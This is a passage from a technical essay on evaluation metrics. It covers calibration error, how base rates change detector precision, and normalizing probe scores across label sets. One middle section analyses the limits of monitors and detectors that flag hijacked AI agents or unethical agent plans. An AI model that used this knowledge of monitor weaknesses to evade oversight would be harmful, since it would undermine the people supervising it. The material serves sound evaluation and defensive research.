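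Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulations modeled on ten real image classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted one curve for how often each confidence level occurred and another for accuracy at each level. They could then calculate the true calibration error, draw artificial test sets and see how far the estimates were off. Their version of ECE squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its values aren't directly comparable with those above.

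Estimates of calibration error were most inflated for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests make well and poorly calibrated models look more alike. A network's training dataset influenced this bias more than its design did, which makes calibration errors harder to compare between tasks.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how many test cases are needed to detect miscalibration if 5% of perfectly calibrated models may be wrongly flagged. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Many differences between calibration errors on small benchmarks are therefore too small to interpret.

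Fewer bins reduce the influence of chance but can hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a wide bin. With unlimited data, binning can only make the estimate too low. With limited data, the estimate can be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set.

### Rankings that did not carry over

Different scales would be a smaller problem if the best-calibrated model on one task were also the best calibrated on others. Tao and colleagues tested this with 39,234 network designs from *NATS-Bench*, a public collection of image classifiers. Each design was trained on three datasets, for a total of 117,702 networks. According to *NATS-Bench* (2020), the datasets have 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 100 (CIFAR-100) and 120 (a reduced version of ImageNet).

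Tao and colleagues ranked 6,466 of the designs by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the one on CIFAR-100 and none with the one on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet agreed more closely.

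The two datasets that agreed best, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, also had similar numbers of classes. The number of classes could therefore explain the agreement, but both datasets are also harder than CIFAR-10, so the study can't separate the effect of class count from that of difficulty. Chance is a less likely explanation. The reduced ImageNet has only 3,000 test images, compared with 10,000 for each of the others, so noise should have weakened its agreement with CIFAR-100 too.

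Dividing all the errors on a dataset by the same number, such as 1 − 1/K, would not have made the rankings agree, because it rescales the errors without changing their order. Dividing by each network's own error rate could change the rankings, but they still might not agree.

Rankings of networks by calibration error can also change on a single dataset. In one comparison by Tao and colleagues, the ranking by ECE with 15 bins had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking with 100 bins and 0.70 with the ranking with 500. Its correlation with the ranking after temperature scaling was only 0.05. Temperature scaling is a routine adjustment that divides all of a network's logits by one number, chosen on separate data to make its probabilities fit better. In this comparison, the ranking before temperature scaling gave almost no information about which networks would be best calibrated after it.

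### Removing the chance error

Debiased estimators correct for the part of ECE that comes from chance. One method estimates how much of the gap in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues instead propose the monotonic sweep, which starts with two bins of equal size and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It stops when accuracy drops at higher confidence, because such a drop is probably noise.

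On simulations of the real classifiers, the sweep had about 31% less bias than the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice was correct for seven classifiers with the sweep and for three with ordinary ECE.

A debiased estimate can also show that a difference is too small to matter. Rahimi and colleagues applied three recalibration methods to a network trained on CIFAR-100 and got ordinary calibration errors of 0.0075, 0.0090 and 0.0114, but the debiased error was zero for all three.

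Debiasing makes calibration errors from tests of different sizes more comparable. It doesn't change the maximum possible overconfidence, and base-rate forecasts still get a perfect score. The guesser's top-label error also stays close to 1 − 1/K, because almost none of it comes from sampling noise.

### Counting forecasts that fail a test

For rare events, even serious errors produce small gaps between the forecast and the actual frequency. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, compare a forecast of 49% for an event that happens 50% of the time with a forecast of 0.01% for one that happens 1% of the time. Both gaps are about one percentage point, but the forecast for the rare event is too low by a factor of 100.

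They therefore replace the size of the gap with a statistical test. For each forecast, the test checks whether the outcomes in its bin would be surprising if the forecast were correct. The test-based calibration error is the percentage of forecasts that fail, so it always ranges from 0 to 100.

In a simulation, Matsubara and colleagues trained a simple model on data with 1% positive cases and tested it on 6,000 cases with no positives. The model was miscalibrated for the test data, but its ECE was 0.0094. A well-calibrated model on balanced data had a higher ECE, 0.0138, mostly because of chance. The test-based error was 95.5% for the miscalibrated model and 7.3% for the calibrated one, which is the correct order.

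Test-based error also gives the fully confident guesser the same score for every K. A single wrong answer rules out a forecast of 100%, so all of the guesser's forecasts fail in any reasonably large test.

But the fixed range doesn't make the scores comparable, because they depend on the number of cases. Suppose a forecaster always says 52% and the event happens 50% of the time. The chance that the forecasts fail a significance test at the usual 5% level is about 7% with 100 cases and about 98% with 10,000. The same 2-point error therefore usually scores 0 on the smaller set and 100 on the larger one. Lane points out more generally that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, since real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly.

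Matsubara and colleagues report a case like this. The network ResNet-152 estimated the probability that each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs showed a dog. The average gap was only 0.12 points, yet 16% of the forecasts failed the test. The test-based error also depends on the bins. For the miscalibrated model in the simulation, switching to ten bins of equal size lowered this error from 95.5% to 68.7%.

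The test-based error helps check whether miscalibration is detectable in a given dataset, but it measures the size of the miscalibration poorly. For more than two classes, it also requires averaging over the classes again.

### Calibration loss as a share of the total

Ferrer's alternative, like the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, compares a proper score before and after recalibration. Ferrer fits the recalibration method on other data and reports the share of the original loss that it removed:

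relative calibration loss = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

Because proper scores use all K probabilities, this measure can detect problems that the top-label error misses. Ferrer simulated a task with ten classes in which one class made up 90% of the cases. One system's probabilities were computed correctly except that a different class was treated as the common one. This error lowered its accuracy from about 97% to 89%, slightly worse than always naming the common class. Its ECE was only 0.02, because the error changed 10% of its answers and hardly affected its confidence in the others. But recalibration removed 74% of its log loss and 76% of its Brier score.

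The calibration loss also depends on the recalibration method. Ferrer's figures come from a method that can raise or lower the probability of each class separately, which reduced the log loss (relative to a forecast of the base rates) from 0.50 to 0.13. Temperature scaling can't adjust classes separately, and it left the log loss at 0.50. It would therefore have given a calibration loss of about 0% instead of 74%. Researchers should use the same recalibration method when comparing results across studies.

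For the fully confident guesser, the relative loss is 50% whatever K is. Each wrong answer has a Brier score of 2, so the average score is 2(1 − 1/K). Recalibration makes the forecasts uniform, which halves the average to 1 − 1/K.

For less extreme forecasters, K matters again. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to one option and spreads the rest evenly, but is right only 60% of the time, with the other outcomes equally common. The next table compares this forecaster with the guesser:

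| Measure | 70% forecaster, K = 2 | 70% forecaster, K = 10 | Guesser, K = 2 | Guesser, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Class-wise error, averaged | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Overconfidence divided by error rate | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Test-based error, very large test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative calibration loss (Brier) | 4% | 1.8% | 50% | 50% |

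The relative loss of the 70% forecaster falls from 4% to 1.8% because the total loss is larger with ten options and the error in the other probabilities is divided among more of them. Relative calibration loss is also misleading when a model is nearly perfect. If a model is always right but reports 99% confidence, recalibration can remove all of its tiny loss, so its relative calibration loss is 100%. Reporting the loss itself next to the percentage prevents this misunderstanding.

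The 70% forecaster has the same top-label error with two options as with ten, which is right for someone deciding how much to trust a single answer. The guesser's error really is larger with ten options, because the guesser still claims 100% confidence but is right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Only the number of options has changed, so the larger error doesn't mean the guesser has become worse at judging confidence.

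## How do base rates change what a detector's score means?

A detector answers a yes/no question, such as whether a message is spam, so it always has two possible outcomes. The base rate, however, varies between tasks. Researchers often test detectors on balanced data, with as many positives as negatives, but people then use them where positives are one case in fifty or one in a thousand. This change leaves some common scores the same and sharply lowers others.

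### Five measures

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are spam. A filter flags 80 of the spam messages and 180 of the 900 real ones.

- The hit rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 80/100 = 80%. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 180/900 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, here 80/260 = 31%.

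Most detectors give each case a score, and the user flags cases that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false positive rate. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of hit rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against hit rate.

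The hit rate is calculated only from positives and the false positive rate only from negatives, so neither depends on how common positives are. AUROC combines only these two rates, so it doesn't depend on the base rate either. Precision is calculated from flagged cases in both classes, so it does depend on the base rate, and so does AUPRC, which is calculated from precision and the hit rate.

If a detector scores cases at random, the cases it flags are a random sample, so the expected share of positives among them is the base rate at any threshold. A random detector's expected AUPRC therefore equals the base rate, while its expected AUROC is always 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.3 is worse than chance on balanced data, but 300 times chance when one case in a thousand is positive. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) states that even a good detector's precision-recall curve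 ends at the base rate. At that point the detector flags every case, so recall is 1 and precision is the share of positives in the whole dataset.

The number of outcomes also affects how to interpret these areas in tasks with many classes. *KIGNet* (2025), a study of particle physics data, treats each class in turn as the positive one and averages the results. With K balanced classes, each class has a base rate of 1/K, so random scoring gives an average AUPRC of 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten and 0.01 with 100, but an average AUROC of 0.5 in every case.

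### From hit rate to precision

Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate. Out of N cases, bN are positive, and the detector flags bHN of them. The other (1 − b)N are negative, and it flags (1 − b)FN of those. Precision is the first number of flagged cases divided by the total:

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The ratio of true to false alerts is H/F multiplied by b/(1 − b), where H is the hit rate, F is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. An alert from a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false positive rate therefore multiplies the odds that a case is positive by four, whatever those odds were before.

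| Base rate | Precision | False alerts per true alert | False positive rate needed for a precision of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.31 | 2.25 | 8.9% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 12 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 250 | 0.08% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The last column assumes its hit rate stays at 80%. For half of its alerts to be correct at a 0.1% base rate, it would have to flag only 1/250 as many negatives as it does now.

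Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested a version of this formula on simulated data. He measured a classifier on balanced data, then used the formula to predict its precision-recall curve with one positive for every ten negatives. The prediction matched the actual curve well.

### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the activity records of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) and flag the hijacked ones. It also audited eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets with both positives and negatives, positives made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The detector in the table above would have a precision of 0.43 at a base rate of 16% and 0.96 at 86%.

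One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built comes close to that example. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it had a hit rate of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. The test data were almost balanced, so its precision works out to 0.80. With the same hit and false positive rates, precision would be 0.076 at a 2% base rate, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and 0.0040 at a 0.1% base rate.

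The next table compares this detector, labeled "combined", with three others and random scoring. The monitor is a language model that judges an agent's actions.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC at 1% | AUPRC at 2% | AUPRC at 10% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.020 |
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 | 0.054 |
| Monitor | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 | 0.083 |
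| Combined | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 | 0.076 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 | 0.238 |

The sequence network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher than the combined detector's, but its precision is three times as high, because it flags 4.5% of negatives instead of 19.2%. Its hit rate is lower, at 68.2%.

Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC and very different precision. On a second benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues ran the monitor with two different language models, using each model's own yes/no verdicts. The AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934. At a 2% base rate, the precisions were 0.096 and 0.320, because the less precise version flagged 17.3% of the harmless records and the other flagged 3.8%. The higher precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.59.

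Precision also depends on which negatives are in the test. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless records that are harder to tell from positives. About 27% of the test's negatives were hard. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 0.117 if none of the negatives were hard and 0.039 if all of them were.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as the base rate, but this is true only for moderate changes in the base rate. Going from only hard negatives to no hard negatives has the same effect on precision as raising the base rate from 1% to 3.2%. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10%, the full range they consider, increases precision from 0.039 to 0.31, which is more than any change in the mix of these negatives does.

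AUROC also depends on the mix of cases within each class. If a test has two kinds of negatives, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. So when positives become rarer, AUROC stays the same only if the mix within each class stays the same.

A detector with no false positives on a small test can still have low precision when positives are rare. Another detector in the study flagged none of the 825 negatives, largely because it recognized stock text from the program that generated the data. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.4%, so its precision could be as low as 0.77 at a 2% base rate and about 0.15 at a 0.1% base rate.

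### Precision at an 8% base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows a model the opening steps of a plan and asks whether the plan will end in an unethical act. Half of the plans do. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

A detector that flags everything in balanced data has a precision of 0.5, a hit rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model in the benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably flagged everything or nearly everything. GPT-4o had a lower average F1, 0.613. At an 8% base rate, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.15.

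*PreAct-Bench* therefore also reports precision at an 8% base rate. This is roughly the share of malicious requests among real user queries, which is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave.

| Model | Share of unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 1.000 |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 45% | 0.828 |
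| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 27% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 52% | 0.878 |

On balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 versus 0.815). At an 8% base rate, the figures in the table give Gemma an F1 of about 0.50 and GPT-5.4 about 0.82. If only 0.8% of plans were unethical, Gemma's precision would drop to about 0.05.

The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 0.70. None of these models passes, and neither does GPT-OSS-120B.

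These precisions depend on very few cases. In the academic subject area, GPT-5-mini had a hit rate of 76.5% and a precision of 0.930, which corresponds to one false positive among 200 ethical plans. Precision would have been 1.000 with no false positives and 0.87 with two. The difference between 0.892 and 0.878 in the table is therefore too small to interpret.

### Reasoning and low false positive rates

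In *PreAct-Bench*, both Qwen3 models in the table missed more unethical plans when they reasoned before answering, and their F1 fell. On other tasks, reasoning can raise accuracy but make a detector worse at the strict thresholds needed when positives are rare.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied detectors of unsafe text and of answers that a source document doesn't support. They took each detector's score from the probability it gave to its verdict, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% for models trained specifically for these tasks. But when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, one safety detector caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At a 2% base rate, its precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually unsafe, would be 0.45 without reasoning and 0.22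 with it.

The cause was overconfidence. After reasoning, the detector gave most texts a probability below 10% or above 90%, even when it was wrong. In one example, its probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A stricter threshold can't remove false positives that score as high as true positives without removing those true positives too.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On questions about Covid-19 research, the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the two scores for each answer caught 79.2%.

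Chegini and colleagues also tried using QwQ-32B's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100, as the score. Without reasoning, this detected no positives at a 1% false positive rate on five of nine safety datasets. Models tend to state only a few numbers, so many cases tie. If more than 1% of negatives share the highest number, no threshold can flag any positives and stay within the limit.

### Three ways to adjust for the base rate

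The most direct adjustment is to recompute precision at a chosen reference base rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by reweighting the false positives (FP) against the true positives (TP):

precision at b₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b))

b is the base rate in the test and b₀ is the reference base rate. Suppose a balanced test gives 400 true positives and 100 false positives. If the reference base rate is 2%, w is 49, so the 100 false positives count as 4,900 and precision is 400/(400 + 4,900) ≈ 0.08, the same as in the first table. Repeating this calculation at every threshold gives an AUPRC for the reference base rate, which is how Abbasi and colleagues obtained theirs.

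You can also get the same result by discarding cases at random until the test has the desired base rate, but this adds noise. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the uncertainty interval for the combined detector's AUPRC was 2.46 times as wide.

Siblini and colleagues show why the adjustment is useful. The AUPRC of a fraud detector fell over time, but so did the share of fraudulent payments, so they couldn't tell from the raw score whether the detector had got worse. They recommend choosing a reference base rate that fits the task instead of an arbitrary 50%. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, the ranking of models by AUPRC at a 50% reference was closer to the AUROC ranking than to the original AUPRC ranking.

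The adjustment assumes that only the proportions of the classes differ. It can't correct for harder negatives.

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale both axes of the precision-recall curve:

precision gain = (precision − b) / ((1 − b) × precision)

recall gain = (hit rate − b) / ((1 − b) × hit rate)

Without the extra factor in the denominator, these formulas would be the usual correction for chance, with the base rate as the chance level. The extra factor comes from applying the correction to 1/precision and 1/(hit rate). Flach and Kull do this because F1 averages those reciprocals, whereas the area under an ordinary precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision itself. In their experiments, AUPRC could easily favor models with a lower expected F1.

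Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − F/H, so the base rate cancels out. Recall gain still depends on it:

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gain, H = 80%, F = 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall gain, H = 80% | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.9997 |
| Recall gain, H = 20% | −3 | 0.918 | 0.996 |

At a 0.1% base rate, a detector that catches 20% of positives has almost the same recall gain as one that catches 80%. Precision gain is also hard to interpret, because only values very close to 1 are useful. A precision of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.991, and a precision of 0.5 gives 0.999. Siblini and colleagues call the area under the precision-recall-gain curve "hardly usable" when positives are extremely rare.

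Sometimes the area can't be calculated. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in *meval* that the curve starts where the hit rate equals the base rate, and small tests may have no such point. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are positive and the highest-scoring case is one of them. The first possible hit rate is then 10%, ten times the base rate, and the first possible recall gain is 0.91, so most of the curve is missing. Sutariya and Petersen instead calculate the area from a chosen minimum recall gain upwards.

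The third option is the hit rate at a fixed false positive rate, which Chegini and colleagues used. For a limit α, it is

hit rate at α = the highest H among thresholds with F ≤ α

The hit rate at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is comparable across tests. But the same false positive limit can be strict in one application and far too loose in another. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) objects that even a small false positive rate can mean that many of the alerts are false. With a 40% hit rate and a 1% false positive rate, 55% of alerts are false at a 2% base rate and 96% at 0.1%. The paper favors maximizing the hit rate under a limit on the share of alerts that are false. That limit is easier to interpret, but whether a detector meets it depends on the base rate.

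### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false positive rate divides false positives by a very large number of negatives, so it can look low even when there are many false alerts.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the rarity of positive cases is not a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC for comparing models. They found 424 papers that claimed it was. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

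Their main argument concerns which mistakes each measure penalizes. Setting the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and averaging gives

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (F / share of cases flagged)

Mistakes near the top of the ranking affect AUPRC far more than mistakes lower down, because precision divides by the number of cases flagged, which is small near the top. Suppose 100 cases include two positives, ranked 2nd and 51st. Moving the first positive up one place, past a negative, raises AUPRC from 0.27 to 0.52. Moving the second up one place raises it by less than 0.001. Either change raises AUROC by 0.005.

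AUPRC can therefore favor groups in which positives are common, because their members fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall score. Choosing by AUPRC mostly helped the 5% group, and in one version the 1% group's AUROC fell. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups about equally. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar, and the bias grew as the base rates diverged. The same problem could arise in a benchmark that pools tasks with different base rates, because AUPRC would increase mostly through progress on the tasks with many positives.

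The case for AUPRC is based on how people use detectors. Siblini and colleagues stress that false alerts annoy users and waste the time of whoever checks them. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict connections in networks, argues that positives are inherently rare in this task, so tests on balanced data can mislead. With ten negatives per positive, AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods quite differently, and the study recommends AUPRC as the first choice.

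McDermott and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for costly drug experiments. They recommend AUROC when missed positives do serious harm, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. The remaining dispute is whether rarity alone should decide between the two metrics, and their argument that it shouldn't is convincing. A screening test for a rare cancer has few positives, but its purpose is to miss as few of them as possible, and finding those with low scores adds little to AUPRC.

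The choice between ROC area and precision-recall area doesn't always affect which detector ranks higher. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* states that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. The two areas can therefore rank the detectors differently only when the curves cross. Crossing seems to matter more when positives are rare. Siblini and colleagues compared how ten measures ranked models on 614 datasets, most of them roughly balanced. Even the measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many of the correlations were low.

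In the hijacked-agent study, AUROC and AUPRC rank the two detectors differently. The monitor had a higher AUROC than the behavior-only detector (0.856 vs. 0.830) but a lower AUPRC at a 2% base rate (0.089 vs. 0.152). At the thresholds the study used, the monitor had higher precision (0.083 vs. 0.054) at a similar hit rate. Its AUPRC is low because of mistakes at the very top of its ranking, which would matter to someone who can check only a handful of alerts. For someone who wants to catch about 80% of positives, the monitor is the better choice despite its lower AUPRC.

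A user who knows the threshold and the approximate base rate can judge a detector directly by its precision and hit rate at that threshold, without AUROC or AUPRC. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated base rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with AUROC, AUPRC and the mix of negatives. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, likewise propose stating the base rate behind any precision figure for systems that intervene during suspected deepfake calls.

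AUROC remains the better choice for comparing groups or datasets with different base rates, but equal AUROCs don't mean that one threshold suits them all. Sutariya and Petersen tested a model that reads chest X-rays and found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But at a shared threshold, the groups differed significantly in how often the model labeled sick patients "no finding", which is the false positive rate for that label.

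## Can probes trained on different label sets be put on one scale?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers run the model on labeled texts and record the activations at one layer, often a few thousand numbers per word or text. They train the classifier to predict the labels from these numbers, without changing the model, and test it on texts they held back. Most researchers use logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and turns the sums into probabilities.

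Suppose one probe is right 90% of the time about whether a statement is true, and another is right 60% of the time about which of 17 parts of speech a word is. The table assumes that the labels are balanced and that each probe gives its top label a probability equal to its accuracy and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels.

| Measure | 90% with 2 labels | 60% with 17 labels |
|---|---|---|
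| Accuracy corrected for chance | 0.800 | 0.575 |
| Accuracy relative to chance | 1.8 times | 10.2 times |
| Information about the label (bits) | 0.53 | 1.52 |
| Information as a share of label entropy | 53% | 37% |

The part-of-speech probe provides almost three times as much information as the true/false probe, but a smaller share of the information in its labels. If 90% of the statements are true, the true/false probe may provide no information, because always answering "true" would do just as well.

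Real label sets are often unbalanced. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained logistic regression probes for five properties of words and phrases, both on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The last column below shows probe accuracy on the trained model, corrected for chance using the share of the most common label as the chance level.

| Property | Labels | Most common label | Accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Accuracy, random GPT-2 | Corrected accuracy |
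|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 12.6% | 89.6% | 38.8% | 0.88 |
| Kind of named entity | 18 | 15.9% | 87.8% | 29.8% | 0.86 |
| Role in the sentence | 66 | 33.4% | 77.4% | 48.0% | 0.66 |
| Kind of phrase | 30 | 35.7% | 71.3% | 42.7% | 0.55 |
| Same referent or not | 2 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 0.13 |

The yes/no probe in the last row has higher raw accuracy than the probes for roles and phrases, but it barely beats always guessing the more common answer.

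### Control tasks and selectivity

A model with random weights has learned no grammar, yet the probe for roles still got 48% right on it, well above the 33% for the most common label. The probe itself must have learned part of the task from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this ability with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the method has three steps:

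1. Give each distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the tags are. "Cat" might become an adverb, and it stays one in every sentence.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
3. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Grammar doesn't help with the random tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could memorize almost any labeling, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity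 to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real tags, which fell to 97.2%.

The maximum selectivity depends on the label set. With two balanced labels, a probe gets about half of the random labels right by luck, so selectivity can't exceed about 50 points. With 17 labels, the limit is 94. Dividing selectivity by one minus the chance level gives every label set the same maximum, but it doesn't make the random tasks equally hard. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that find which other word in the sentence a word depends on. The random version of that task gives each word one of three rules, such as "always choose the first word", and three rules are easier to memorize than 45 tags. A simple probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the random one, but we can't rank its selectivity of 6.6 points against the 26.0 for parts of speech because the random tasks differ in difficulty.

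Another objection is that accuracy on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe. Li and colleagues gave each word a random tag and compared probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a version with random weights. Logistic regression got 48.8% of the tags right on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one. A small neural network got 69.6% and 45.7%. If the task measured only a probe's ability to memorize, each probe would have scored the same on both models. Trained activations apparently make it easier to recognize the word.

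The choice of test can reverse a probe's ranking. Li and colleagues' method trains a prefix to the input that makes GPT-2 itself output the label. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. But on the random GPT-2 it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, so by that test it learned the least on its own.

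Selectivity is better understood as a comparison of how well a probe can extract the property and the word's identity from the same activations. It is still useful for comparing layers. In ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

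Another control keeps the real labels and randomizes the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that this control and the random-label control have nearly the same error in theory if both use log loss instead of accuracy. They also compared the two on more than 10,000 probe settings and concluded that the results "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English (with 17 parts of speech), 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Within the random-label control, rankings by accuracy and by loss had correlations of 0.13 or less, so the choice between accuracy and loss also changes which probes look best.

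### Information as a share of label entropy

Let Y be the label and R the activations. The information that R contains about Y is the uncertainty it removes:

I = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the label entropy. H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of each label given the activations. Nobody knows those probabilities, but Zhu and Rudzicz show how the probe's log loss relates to them:

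loss = H(Y | R) + D

D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

I = H(Y) − loss + D ≥ H(Y) − loss

The label entropy H(Y) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the information. The loss has to come from held-out data, because a probe can reduce its training loss to almost zero by memorizing. Dividing the bound by H(Y) gives 1 − loss/H(Y), a log skill score with the base rates as the baseline.

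Accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) derives the range of information estimates that a given accuracy allows. For 60% accuracy on 17 balanced labels, if the probe assigns every label a probability of at least 0.1%, the estimate can be anywhere from −2.4 to 3.7 bits.

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of classes. They trained probes to identify spoken words from the activations of XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, and changed the minimum number of recordings a word needed to be included. A lower minimum brings in rarer words, so there are more classes and their frequencies are less equal. The label entropy changed greatly, but the information estimate divided by label entropy stayed roughly the same.

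This is good evidence for the normalization when one label set is a larger or smaller version of another. It's weaker evidence for comparing unrelated properties, such as words and deception. Even in this experiment, the pattern across layers depended on the number of words, with the linear probe's estimate peaking in the middle layers when there were many words but not when there were fewer.

Each layer is computed from the one before and can't add information about the word, so the peak can't mean that the middle layers contain the most information. A linear probe misses information that later layers encode in a more complicated way. When Choi and colleagues retrained the later layers along with the probe, the estimates were higher, and the number of classes made little difference to the pattern. A low normalized estimate may therefore reflect a weak probe, and how much the probe misses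 can vary with the label set.

### Unbalanced answer letters

Assuming that labels are balanced inflates the lower bound. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of a model that answers questions about images, then trained probes to predict the correct answer's letter on V\*Bench, a test with 191 questions. The answer was A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23.

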